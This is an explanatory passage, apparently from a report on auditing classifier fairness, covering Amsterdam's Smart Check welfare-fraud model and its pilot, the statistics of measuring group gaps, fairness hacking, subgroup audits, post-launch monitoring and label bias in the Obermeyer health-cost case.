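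A limit should also reflect what a flag does to people. In its worked example, *Aequitas* passes any group whose rate is between 0.8 and 1.25 times that of a reference group, but a gap of that size is harder to tolerate when a flag leads to a home visit than when it leads to a reminder letter. For the benefits office, each percentage point of FPR means ten needless checks for every 1,000 honest claimants. The office might therefore decide that the groups' FPRs may differ by at most three points, that neither may be more than 1.5 times the other, and that neither may exceed 7%. Its classifier fails all three tests. The ratio limit is needed because a gap of three points is large when rates are low, and the ceiling is needed because two groups can have equal rates that are both far too high.

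### Four verdicts on Smart Check

Amsterdam made most of these choices explicitly when it developed Smart Check, a classifier meant to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so a wrong flag could be very unpleasant even though the model never rejected anyone by itself. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee was to check each flag, another to investigate and a third to make the final decision.

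Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model's code and its results for several groups. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged scores above 0.56. It did not use sex or nationality. The table compares the first version's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Metric | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
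| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% | 1.53 |
| FPR | 43.88% | 25.86% | 1.70 |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% | 1.29 |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | 0.84 |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three metrics but better on the last, the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. Someone who wanted to defend the model could have reported only that rate and claimed that the model favored non-Dutch applicants.

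Different base rates help explain the reversal. The figures imply that staff considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. Caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of cases. The city had trained the model on past investigations, so the cases it learned from were far more suspicious than ordinary ones. The city admitted that the labels were also partly a matter of opinion.

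For its primary metric, the city chose the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Following the punitive rule, it reasoned that an investigation without cause does harm, so no group should bear more than its share of such investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that a measure of the model's efficiency, with little bearing on the burden on vulnerable groups. The chosen metric is also practical because it requires labels only for flagged cases.

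The FPR would have better matched the harm the city had in mind, because the wrongly flagged share understates the burden on honest members of a group with a high base rate. If the city had wrongly flagged 13.70% of all applicants in each group, with these base rates, about 34% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have been flagged, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

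### Reweighting the training data

On applications from April 2021 to March 2022, the first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw*. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organizations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

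To correct the nationality gap, the city reweighted its training data, so that some past cases influenced the model more than others. A common formula gives each case the weight

(number of such cases expected if group and label were unrelated) / (actual number of such cases).

In the benefits office, 30% of all claims are wrong, so each group of 1,000 would be expected to have 300 wrong claims. Group A has 400, so each gets a weight of 300/400 = 0.75. Group B has 200, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Correct claims get weights of 1.17 in group A and 0.875 in group B. Each group now counts as having 300 wrong claims and 700 correct ones, so facts typical of group A are less useful to a model for predicting error. Amsterdam's weights worked in the same direction. Among applications that merited investigation, the city gave less weight to those from applicants with a non-Western nationality and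 more to those from applicants with a Western one. It did the reverse for applications that did not merit investigation.

As intended, the adjustment made the wrongly flagged shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost the same, and made Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Flags on Dutch applicants had already been less reliable, and flagging more Dutch applicants and fewer others tends to widen that difference.

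Lighthouse Reports calls such a result "mathematically guaranteed", which overstates the impossibility theorems. The theorems rule out exact equality on every metric, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once.

Full-time parents already had a higher FPR than people without children, and reweighting widened that gap. The city later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, since the city had corrected only for nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the project, warned that the model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

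### The pilot and its end

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and Lighthouse Reports found that it was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation.

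The model probably flagged too many applications because it had learned from cases in which more than half deserved investigation, so it scored ordinary applications too high. The city could have raised the threshold to compensate. The reversal is harder to explain. The city may have overcorrected for nationality, but the gap between the sexes also reversed, and the city had made no correction for sex. Monitoring has to continue after launch because the gaps measured on old cases did not reliably predict the gaps in use.

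The city gave a more favorable account of the pilot on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. It reported that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's performance is more persuasive because it published the underlying counts. The city's caution about bias is understandable, though. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%, the z-test would give only about 1.4, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

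The outside analysis also has limits. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the reporters instead sent code to officials, who ran it on the real data and returned totals. So the reporters had to trust the city's numbers, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. The city also failed to reproduce its own split between training and test data. Some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding would explain, though the conclusions were the same. The totals covered one characteristic at a time, so the reporters can't use them to answer de Zwart's question about migrant women.

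In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project manager had wanted to test the model for about another year, but he conceded that the city could not definitely say it did not discriminate. The platform's account also says the city could not be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination. No pilot could have provided that certainty, since neither 1,600 applications nor 100,000 can rule out a small gap. A limit agreed in advance, such as a maximum ratio between groups and a number of applications to test, would have given the alderman a condition that the model could clearly pass or fail.

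In March 2022, before the first bias test, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates that advised the city, called for the project to end. Its members argued that the model threatened citizens' fundamental rights, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A better limit would not have satisfied them. They also objected to particular inputs, including year of birth. The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead with the project.

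The council challenged the first step of the procedure, the decision to use a classifier for this purpose at all, but the city responded mainly by changing later steps. De Zwart suggested using a model instead to look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That system would have been assistive, so the city would have had to watch for the people it missed.

The bias continued after the pilot ended because the city returned to a process that, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory too. An organization that sets a tolerance for a classifier should apply the same tolerance to the alternative, or it may reject the classifier for a fault that the replacement shares.

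### Closing a gap by making someone worse off

Wrongly flagging equal shares of both groups in Amsterdam could have meant fewer needless investigations of foreigners, more needless investigations of Dutch people, or both. Closing a gap by treating the better-off group worse, without helping the other group, is called leveling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients. Its developers first reclassify doubtful Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If recall rises from 60% to 70% for Black patients and is 80% for white patients, the developers could then close the remaining gap by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk. One in ten of the white patients who will develop cancer would lose their warning, with no benefit to Black patients.

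Standard methods tend to close a gap partly by making results worse for one group, because they look for the most accurate model among those that meet the equality condition. Changing the classification of doubtful cases reduces accuracy only a little, and both groups have doubtful cases, so the most accurate solution usually raises one group's rate and lowers the other's until they match. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran example code from two popular toolkits. One of the methods, reweighting, which Amsterdam also used, closed the gap on a German credit dataset partly by making results worse for men. Reports that give only the size of the gap hide these losses, so an organization should publish each group's rate before and after any adjustment.

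Meta's settlement is an example of the problem outside the laboratory. Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's correction and one without. The correction reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. When the researchers instead divided the budget directly among groups, they reached more people in every group than with Meta's method, and at a lower cost, so the settlement's goal did not require the loss of reach.

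Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the demand for equality with a minimum for every group:

M(a) ≥ t for every group a,

where M is a rate that people benefit from, such as recall in cancer screening, and t is the lowest acceptable level. Lowering the better-off group's rate no longer helps to meet the condition. On a standard dataset about income, they raised women's rate of favorable predictions to the men's level without lowering the men's, though they sacrificed more accuracy than the usual method does. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that this is a whole family of criteria, because somebody still has to choose M. A minimum selection rate would make sense for a screening test and be absurd for fraud investigations.

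A minimum alone does not entirely prevent leveling down. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a toolkit that supports such minimums, warns that a group well above the minimum can still lose recall if the loss makes the model more accurate overall. The toolkit therefore has a separate option to enforce leveling up.

The benefits office's equivalent of a minimum is its 7% ceiling on the FPR. Its three-score model, which flags every claim scoring above 0.5, has FPRs of 13.0% in group A and 6.6% in group B. The office could stop flagging group A's claims that score 0.6. This would lower group A's FPR to 5.0% and spare 48 honest claimants a check, but it would also miss 72 more wrong claims. The office would then meet all three of its limits, but it would treat claims with the same score differently depending on the claimant's group.

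The office could instead stop flagging claims that score 0.6 in both groups. Another 48 honest claimants, all in group B, would avoid a check, and that group's FPR would fall to 0.6%, but the office would miss another 72 wrong claims. Honest claimants in both groups would be better off than under the original threshold, yet the gap would be 4.4 points, over the three-point limit. Checking more honest people in group B just to meet the limit would be leveling down. Catching the 72 wrong claims might be a good reason for those checks, but narrowing the gap is not. A limit on the gap should therefore prompt a review of the options, while the ceiling can be binding.

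Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that only leveling up is morally, ethically and legally satisfactory, but their own examples suggest that leveling down is sometimes justified. A college that has always overfunded men's sports may have to cut that budget to fund women's teams. A county in Oregon once suspended all marriage licenses while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, which was a temporary way to apply pressure. Neither example justifies missing cancers to equalize a metric between groups.

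Limited capacity can also force a loss on one group. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses that are unavoidable when resources are scarce from those that a fairness method adds needlessly. When Los Angeles can prepare only 150 plans, adding someone from an underserved group means dropping someone else, unless it pays for more plans.

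## Telling a real gap from chance

A classifier would show a somewhat different gap on next month's cases even if the classifier itself didn't change. Before an organization compares a gap with its limit, it needs to know how much of the gap could be due to chance.

### An interval for the gap

The usual 95% confidence interval for a gap between two rates is

(r₁ − r₂) ± 1.96 × √[r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂].

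Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the denominators of those rates. An interval calculated this way contains the true gap in about 95% of samples. In the hypothetical benefits office, the false positive rate (FPR) is 16.7% among group A's 600 correct claims and 6.25% among group B's 800. The gap is 10.4 percentage points, give or take 3.4, so the interval runs from 7.0 to 13.8 points. Even the lower end is more than twice the office's limit of three points.

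With a tenth of the data, the office would have 10 wrong flags among 60 correct claims in group A and 5 among 80 in group B. The gap would still be 10.4 points, but the interval would run from −0.4 to 21.2. The office could not rule out equal treatment or a gap twice as large as the measured one.

Analysts often use the bootstrap for ratios, AUCs and other metrics that have no simple formula for a confidence interval. A computer draws 600 claims at random from group A's 600 correct claims, putting each one back before the next draw, so some claims appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for group B, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

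The software package *fairmetrics* does this, and Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) illustrate it with a model that predicted which hospital patients would die within 28 days. The model's FPR was 8% for women and 3% for men. The interval for that gap runs from 2 to 8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The positive predictive value (PPV) was 62% for women and 66% for men, with an interval for the gap from −21 to 13 points. Women's PPV could still be 21 points lower than men's, so this result does not show that the model's positive predictions are equally reliable for both groups.

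The bootstrap is unreliable when counts are very small. If the office wrongly flagged none of a group's ten correct claims, every resample would contain no wrong flags, and the interval would run from 0% to 0% despite the small sample. The Wilson interval, which the *meval* (2025) toolkit uses for rates such as accuracy and sensitivity, would run from 0% to 28%. Bootstrap intervals also usually leave out the variation from retraining the model. *Fairness Theatre*, for instance, holds each method's learned settings fixed when computing its intervals.

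### When an audit finds nothing

With a tenth of its data, the office would miss a true gap of 10.4 points about half the time. The true gap would have to be about 17 points for the office to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Statisticians call this size the minimum detectable effect, and an audit that reports "no significant difference" should include it.

Showing that a system meets a limit takes more data than finding no clear evidence that it breaks one. To show that its gap is under three points, the office would need the whole confidence interval to lie between −3 and 3 points. That would take about 500 correct claims from each group, even if both groups had a measured FPR of exactly 6.25%.

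Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues calculated these "resolution limits" for selection rates in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025). If a system rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least nine members of a group of ten for the difference to be significant. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, because 35 people who each face a 90% risk of rejection would all be rejected by chance 2.5% of the time.

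Ferrara and colleagues propose replacing fixed limits on a gap with a significance test that adapts to the group's size. This prevents false accusations based on a handful of cases, but it would also flag a trivial gap in a huge group as a violation and clear a system that treats a tiny group terribly. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measures the part of a gap that sampling noise can't explain. For the office's FPR gap, that part would be 7.0 points with all the data and zero with a tenth of it. This measure accounts for the gap's size, but a group too small to produce a significant result still adds nothing to the total. Publishing the gap and its interval, and comparing them with a limit chosen in advance, avoids both problems.

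An audit can also give a clean result because it examined the wrong variables. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure for medical risk models on synthetic data, where they knew the cause of every disparity. The part of the procedure meant to identify that cause was right in all 144 controlled cases. When the researchers gave it the wrong list of suspect variables, it failed in all 48 cases and gave no warning.

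### The largest gap among many groups

Software often summarizes many groups by the difference between the highest and lowest measured rates. This difference overstates the true gap on average, because the highest and lowest rates are likely to be extreme partly by chance. Suppose six groups of 100 people each have the same true rate of 20%. Each measured rate will typically be off by about four points, and the largest gap between any two groups will average about 10 points. In this example, the largest gap would have to exceed about 16 points to be significant at the 5% level.

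Dividing people into more groups increases the largest gap expected by chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, imagine comparing a model's performance across 15 age groups and 40 languages. If every group had 100 members and the same true rate of 20%, the largest measured gap would average about 14 points by age and 17 by language. A developer might then spend months trying to fix the language gap, even though both gaps are due to chance.

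Lum and colleagues recommend measuring how much the rates vary across all groups, then subtracting the variation that chance would produce:

estimated true variance = observed variance − average sampling variance.

For the six groups, the sampling variance is 0.20 × 0.80/100 = 0.0016. The observed variance would also average 0.0016, so the estimate is about zero.

An ordinary bootstrap does not fix the problem, because resampling adds noise to data that is already noisy. In a simulation with 100 equally treated groups of 50 people, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true variance in none of 1,000 runs. After the researchers subtracted both sources of noise, the intervals contained it in 99.7% of runs. On a standard income dataset, the uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age, while the corrected ones included zero. The corrected method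 is good for comparing models or attributes, but an average over 100 groups can hide one for which the model performs very badly.

### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who tests 20 groups separately at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and no gaps exist. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a gap counts as statistically significant only if its p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if chance were the only cause) is below 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

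Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Roy and colleagues use, instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The last p-value below its threshold counts as a finding, and so do all those before it. The first four thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01. If the four smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and no later one was below its threshold, the procedure would report three gaps and Bonferroni only one.

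These corrections come from science, where researchers usually hope to find an effect. A stricter test benefits a company auditing itself, because the company usually hopes to find no gap. It could add 30 irrelevant attributes to a list of 20, which would lower the Bonferroni threshold from 0.0025 to 0.001, and a gap with a p-value of 0.002 would no longer be significant. The list therefore needs to be final before testing starts, and the report should also include the uncorrected intervals.

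### Getting a pass by choosing afterwards

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, distinguish two ways to manipulate an audit. A developer can keep one metric and add or drop attributes until the result looks good, or keep the attributes and search for a metric that the system passes. They call the COMPAS dispute arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but concede that they can't say either side did it on purpose. Both sides gave reasons for their choice of metric, which is different from trying many metrics and publishing only one.

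Developers can also make a model look fairer by choosing which test data to report. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software meant to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20.08 points, compared with about 9 to 11 for the others. But on its best split, its gap was 6.74 points, the smallest of the four. A developer who reported only that split could make logistic regression appear to be the fairest model.

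This can happen without cheating. If the office trained 20 equally accurate models, each with a true FPR gap of 10.4 points, and tested each on a different sample a tenth the size of the office's full data, the smallest of the 20 measured gaps would be close to zero on average. A manager who picked that model would expect equal treatment but get the same 10.4-point gap as before.

Searching among models is still worthwhile. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that when a system has a disparate impact, there is almost always an equally accurate model with a smaller one. The developer has to test the chosen model on data that wasn't used to choose it to find out whether it is really better. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) finds that formal definitions of a less discriminatory model face fundamental difficulties without such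 held-out data.

Developers can even change a finished model's fairness score by changing how they evaluate it. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) tested 61,440 models that predict public health insurance coverage, each in 28 ways. They varied whether to merge racial minorities into one group, whether to leave out some groups, and which part of the population to include. For 94.51% of the models, the equalized odds difference varied by at least 0.9 across these tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of this spread probably arises because the metric takes the largest gap between groups, and the smallest racial group made up only about 0.01% of the data. One or two people can push such a small group's rate to 0% or 100%. A developer could still exploit the spread by picking the evaluation that makes the model look fairest.

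*D-Hacking* recommends that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. Simson and colleagues propose publishing the results of all plausible evaluations together. Registration is better when a decision depends on a fixed limit, because a reader given 28 results still has to decide which one counts.

### Combinations of attributes

A classifier can treat men and women equally, and two ethnic groups equally, while treating some combinations very differently. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor a party. Their example is a classifier that selects all Black men and white women and nobody else. If the four combinations are equally common, it selects half of each race and half of each sex. A milder version in the benefits office, with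 equal numbers of correct claims in each cell, might have these FPRs:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Group B | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Both groups | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Separate audits by sex and by group would show no gap, even though men in group A face five times the risk of women in the same group.

Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so the office's 2,000 claims would average about two each. Kearns and colleagues weight each subgroup's gap by its share of the population, so a 30-point gap in a group that makes up 1% of the population counts as much as a 1-point gap in a group that makes up 30%. This weighting prevents false alarms about tiny groups, but it also gives those groups little protection.

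Kearns and colleagues also prove that finding the worst subgroup is computationally hard in general. In practice, an auditor can train a simple model to predict, from protected attributes alone, which honest claimants the system flags. If the model succeeds, its predictions describe a mistreated subgroup. Kearns and colleagues point out that every imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the group of people it misclassified. Because anyone can define such a group after the fact, the auditor should confirm the finding on new data.

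Fixing a gap for one attribute may also widen another. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested bias-reduction methods on US census data. In 69.9% of the cases where a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex, either the gap across combinations of race and sex grew or accuracy fell for the worst-off combination. Most of this apparent damage was noise, since retraining an ordinary model with a different random seed gave the same pattern 55.0% of the time.

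### Calibrating every subgroup

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated in every one of a large family of overlapping groups. In the office's three-score model, 72 of group A's 120 claims with a score of 0.6 are wrong, which is exactly 60%. But if 27 of the 60 women's claims (45%) and 45 of the 60 men's claims (75%) were wrong, a multicalibrated model would have to give these women and men different scores.

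*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta uses in hundreds of models. The method trains decision trees on the details of each case and its current score to find combinations where the score is too high or too low. It corrects those scores and repeats until predictions on held-out data stop improving. The user lists the relevant attributes but doesn't have to define the groups. Average calibration improved for 86.0% of more than 120 models at Meta. This is good evidence that the method works at scale without ruining predictions, but it does not show how much any particular group benefited.

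*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of cases needed for multicalibration grows with 1/ε³, where ε is the allowed error, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the allowed error therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of four. The extra data is needed when the list of groups grows as the allowed error shrinks, but not when the list is short and fixed. However, even ten overlapping groups can divide people into 1,024 cells.

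Chance also complicates measuring multicalibration. Tax and colleagues compare two models that are both off by 0.05. The error is 20 times typical sampling noise for one model but only twice for the other, which is close to the 1.6 times that a perfectly calibrated model would show. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) found that metrics that don't account for this difference are mostly noise.

### Missing and inferred groups

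All these methods assume that the auditor knows each person's group. Race was missing for about 60% of the pymetrics applicants, and a confidence interval does not cover the uncertainty this creates. Suppose the office knows the group for only half of its correct claims. Among these, it wrongly flagged 50 of 300 in group A and 25 of 400 in group B, so the gap is still 10.4 points. It also wrongly flagged 75 of the 700 claimants whose group it doesn't know. If all 75 belonged to group A and the other 625 to group B, the true gap would be 31 points. If the 75 belonged to group B and the 625 to group A, group B would have the higher rate, by 16 points. Neither extreme is likely, but the auditor can narrow the range only by making an assumption about who leaves the question blank.

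Auditors sometimes infer group membership from names or addresses. Random mistakes in this inference mix the groups and shrink the measured gap. If the office put a fifth of each group's honest claimants in the wrong group, it would measure FPRs of 14.1% and 7.9%, a gap of 6.2 points instead of 10.4. Systematic mistakes can widen or shrink the measured gap. The method of inference also affects the size of each group. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) put 136 documents in the protected ethnic group by matching whole words, but only 59 by using software that recognizes names.

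Tomar tested how missing group data affects which bias-reduction method an audit recommends. Hiding some or all of the group data changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. But two audits with complete data that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the cases sampled, produced different recommendations 53.8% of the time, so the recommendations were unstable even without missing data. The experiment provides little evidence about how missing data affects the measured gap, because Tomar hid the groups only from the bias-reduction methods and used complete data to evaluate the results.

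Tomar proposes that every audit disclose nine things. Three describe the comparison: the methods considered, the rule for choosing among them, and any that produced identical predictions. Three concern its reliability: how much the result changes when the audit is rerun, how many people's groups are unknown, and whether this information is missing more often for some groups than others. The last three are the gaps for combinations of attributes, the accuracy for the worst-off group, and which group that is. New York City already requires hiring audits to report the number of people in unknown categories, but it lets auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. The rerun is probably the most useful addition, since it takes little effort and Tomar knows of no existing standard that requires it.

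### Monitoring after launch

Once a system is in use, some metrics are available immediately, while others have to wait for labels.

| Metric | Labels needed | Earliest the office can calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, impact ratio, average scores, share of people with no recorded group | None | The same day |
| PPV, share of each group wrongly flagged | Flagged cases | When staff finish checking the flags |
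| FPR, false negative rate (FNR), calibration | Flagged cases and a sample of unflagged ones | When staff finish checking both |

Metrics that don't use labels can give an early warning of a change, but they can't identify its cause. If group A's selection rate rose from 40% to 45%, its base rate might have risen to about 49%, or its false positive rate might have risen to 25%, and labels are needed to determine which.

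Labels may take months to arrive, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. The first labels are rarely typical. If staff finish the simple claims first, the early figures will leave out the complicated ones, where wrong flags may be more common. It is safer to group cases by the month of the decision and calculate each month's error rates only once nearly all its labels are in.

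Analysts usually smooth the results with a rolling window, which covers a fixed number of the most recent months. If the office handled 200 claims a month, half from each group, a single month's FPR gap would have a margin of error of about 10.8 points. A ten-month window would reduce the margin to 3.4 points, but if the true gap suddenly grew by ten points, the rolling figure would rise by only about one point a month.

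An alarm on each month's result at the 5% level would sound by chance about once every 20 months. With 20 groups to watch, that becomes about once a month, and staff will soon ignore it. A method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is better at catching small, lasting changes:

S(this month) = max(0, S(last month) + gap − allowance).

The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold. With an allowance of 3 points and a threshold of 22, monthly gaps of 8, 10, 9 and 10 points would raise S to 5, 12, 18 and 25. The alarm would sound in the fourth month, although no single month's gap is significant.

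The threshold is hard to set. Roy and colleagues applied CUSUM to the equalized odds difference for 16 simulated diseases. False alarms and missed changes depended far more on which random set of patients they generated than on the disease. A threshold tuned on one set of patients did not work reliably on another, so a hospital should not simply copy one from elsewhere. Roy and colleagues call their work an initial probe and note that few studies have applied such methods to fairness in medical AI.

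Most of the evidence on drift comes from moving a model to a new population rather than following one in use. In *D-Hacking*, Black and colleagues trained models to keep the gap in selection rates small in one part of Boston, then tested them in another. The logistic regression's gap grew from 8.69 to 30.63 points while its accuracy rose from 81.89% to 91.82%, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would have thought the model had improved. The gap also grew for the other three types of model, and for all four on a second dataset about income. Some growth is expected when developers have minimized a gap on the original data, and moving to a new neighborhood may change the data more abruptly than time would. But gaps can also reverse, as they did in Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check, so an alarm should respond to changes in either direction.

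## Checking the labels and the target

Mistakes in the labels carry over into every metric that compares predictions with labels, and confidence intervals and alarms can't detect them. Suppose the hypothetical benefits office asks new inspectors to recheck group A's 300 confirmed flags without telling them the claimant's group, the classifier's prediction or the first inspector's decision. They conclude that 60 of the claims were correct after all.

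| Group A | Original labels | After the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims that were wrong | 300 | 240 |
| Flagged claims that were correct | 100 | 160 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 300/400 = 75% | 240/400 = 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 100/600 = 16.7% | 160/660 = 24.2% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 100/400 = 25% | 100/340 = 29.4% |

The classifier and its selection rate have not changed. But if group B's labels are correct, the PPV gap grows from zero to 15 percentage points and the FPR gap from 10.4 points to 18.0. The office's confidence interval for the FPR gap reached only 13.8 points because it accounted for chance but not for mistaken labels.

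Label bias means that labeling mistakes are more common for one group than for another, or tend to go in a different direction. Mistakes that are equally common in both groups can also create a false gap between them. Suppose inspectors wrongly record a tenth of all correct claims as wrong, regardless of group or whether the classifier flagged them. The office would then calculate an FNR of 32.6% for group A and 44.6% for group B, although the true rate is 25% in both. Group B has more correct claims to mislabel and fewer wrong ones, so mislabeled claims make up a larger share of the claims recorded as wrong. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) describes experiments that flipped labels in test data and, separately, in training data, and both kinds of error shifted the measured disparities.

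*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that the true gap in FPR, FNR or PPV can even have the opposite sign from the measured one. A small labelling error could reverse the PPV gap in the COMPAS data, where the label is a new arrest rather than a new crime. ProPublica's counts put the PPV about four points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. If about one in ten of the white defendants counted as false positives had committed a new crime that never led to an arrest, and the figures for Black defendants were right, white defendants would have the higher PPV.

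### Predicting cost instead of need

A label can also accurately record the wrong thing. The best-known case involves a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers extra nursing and easier access to appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their medical and insurance records. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

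The algorithm did not use race. It predicted patients' medical costs for the coming year about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked calibration against cost, the algorithm's target, would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, probably because of distrust of the health system, how doctors treated them, and obstacles such as transport and work schedules. A score that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated Black patients' need.

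The study's most famous figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the whole increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the simulation relied on the patients' actual conditions in the year the algorithm was predicting, which no model could have known in advance. When the researchers trained new models on different targets, the change was smaller but still large.

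| Target of the new model | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice among the three targets nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, even though all three are defensible and each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. Doctors had the final say on many patients but made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

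The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training method.

Later work has tried to make this check routine. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has developers check whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a tool that compares possible targets for label bias. Its developers report that, in the health-cost problem, data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased of the three targets. Such a tool can compare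 only targets that someone has already proposed and recorded.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case to examine how a model's inputs also affect which patients it selects. An extra input can improve the prediction of cost but worsen the selection of patients. For example, living far from a hospital may predict low spending because people go without care they need.

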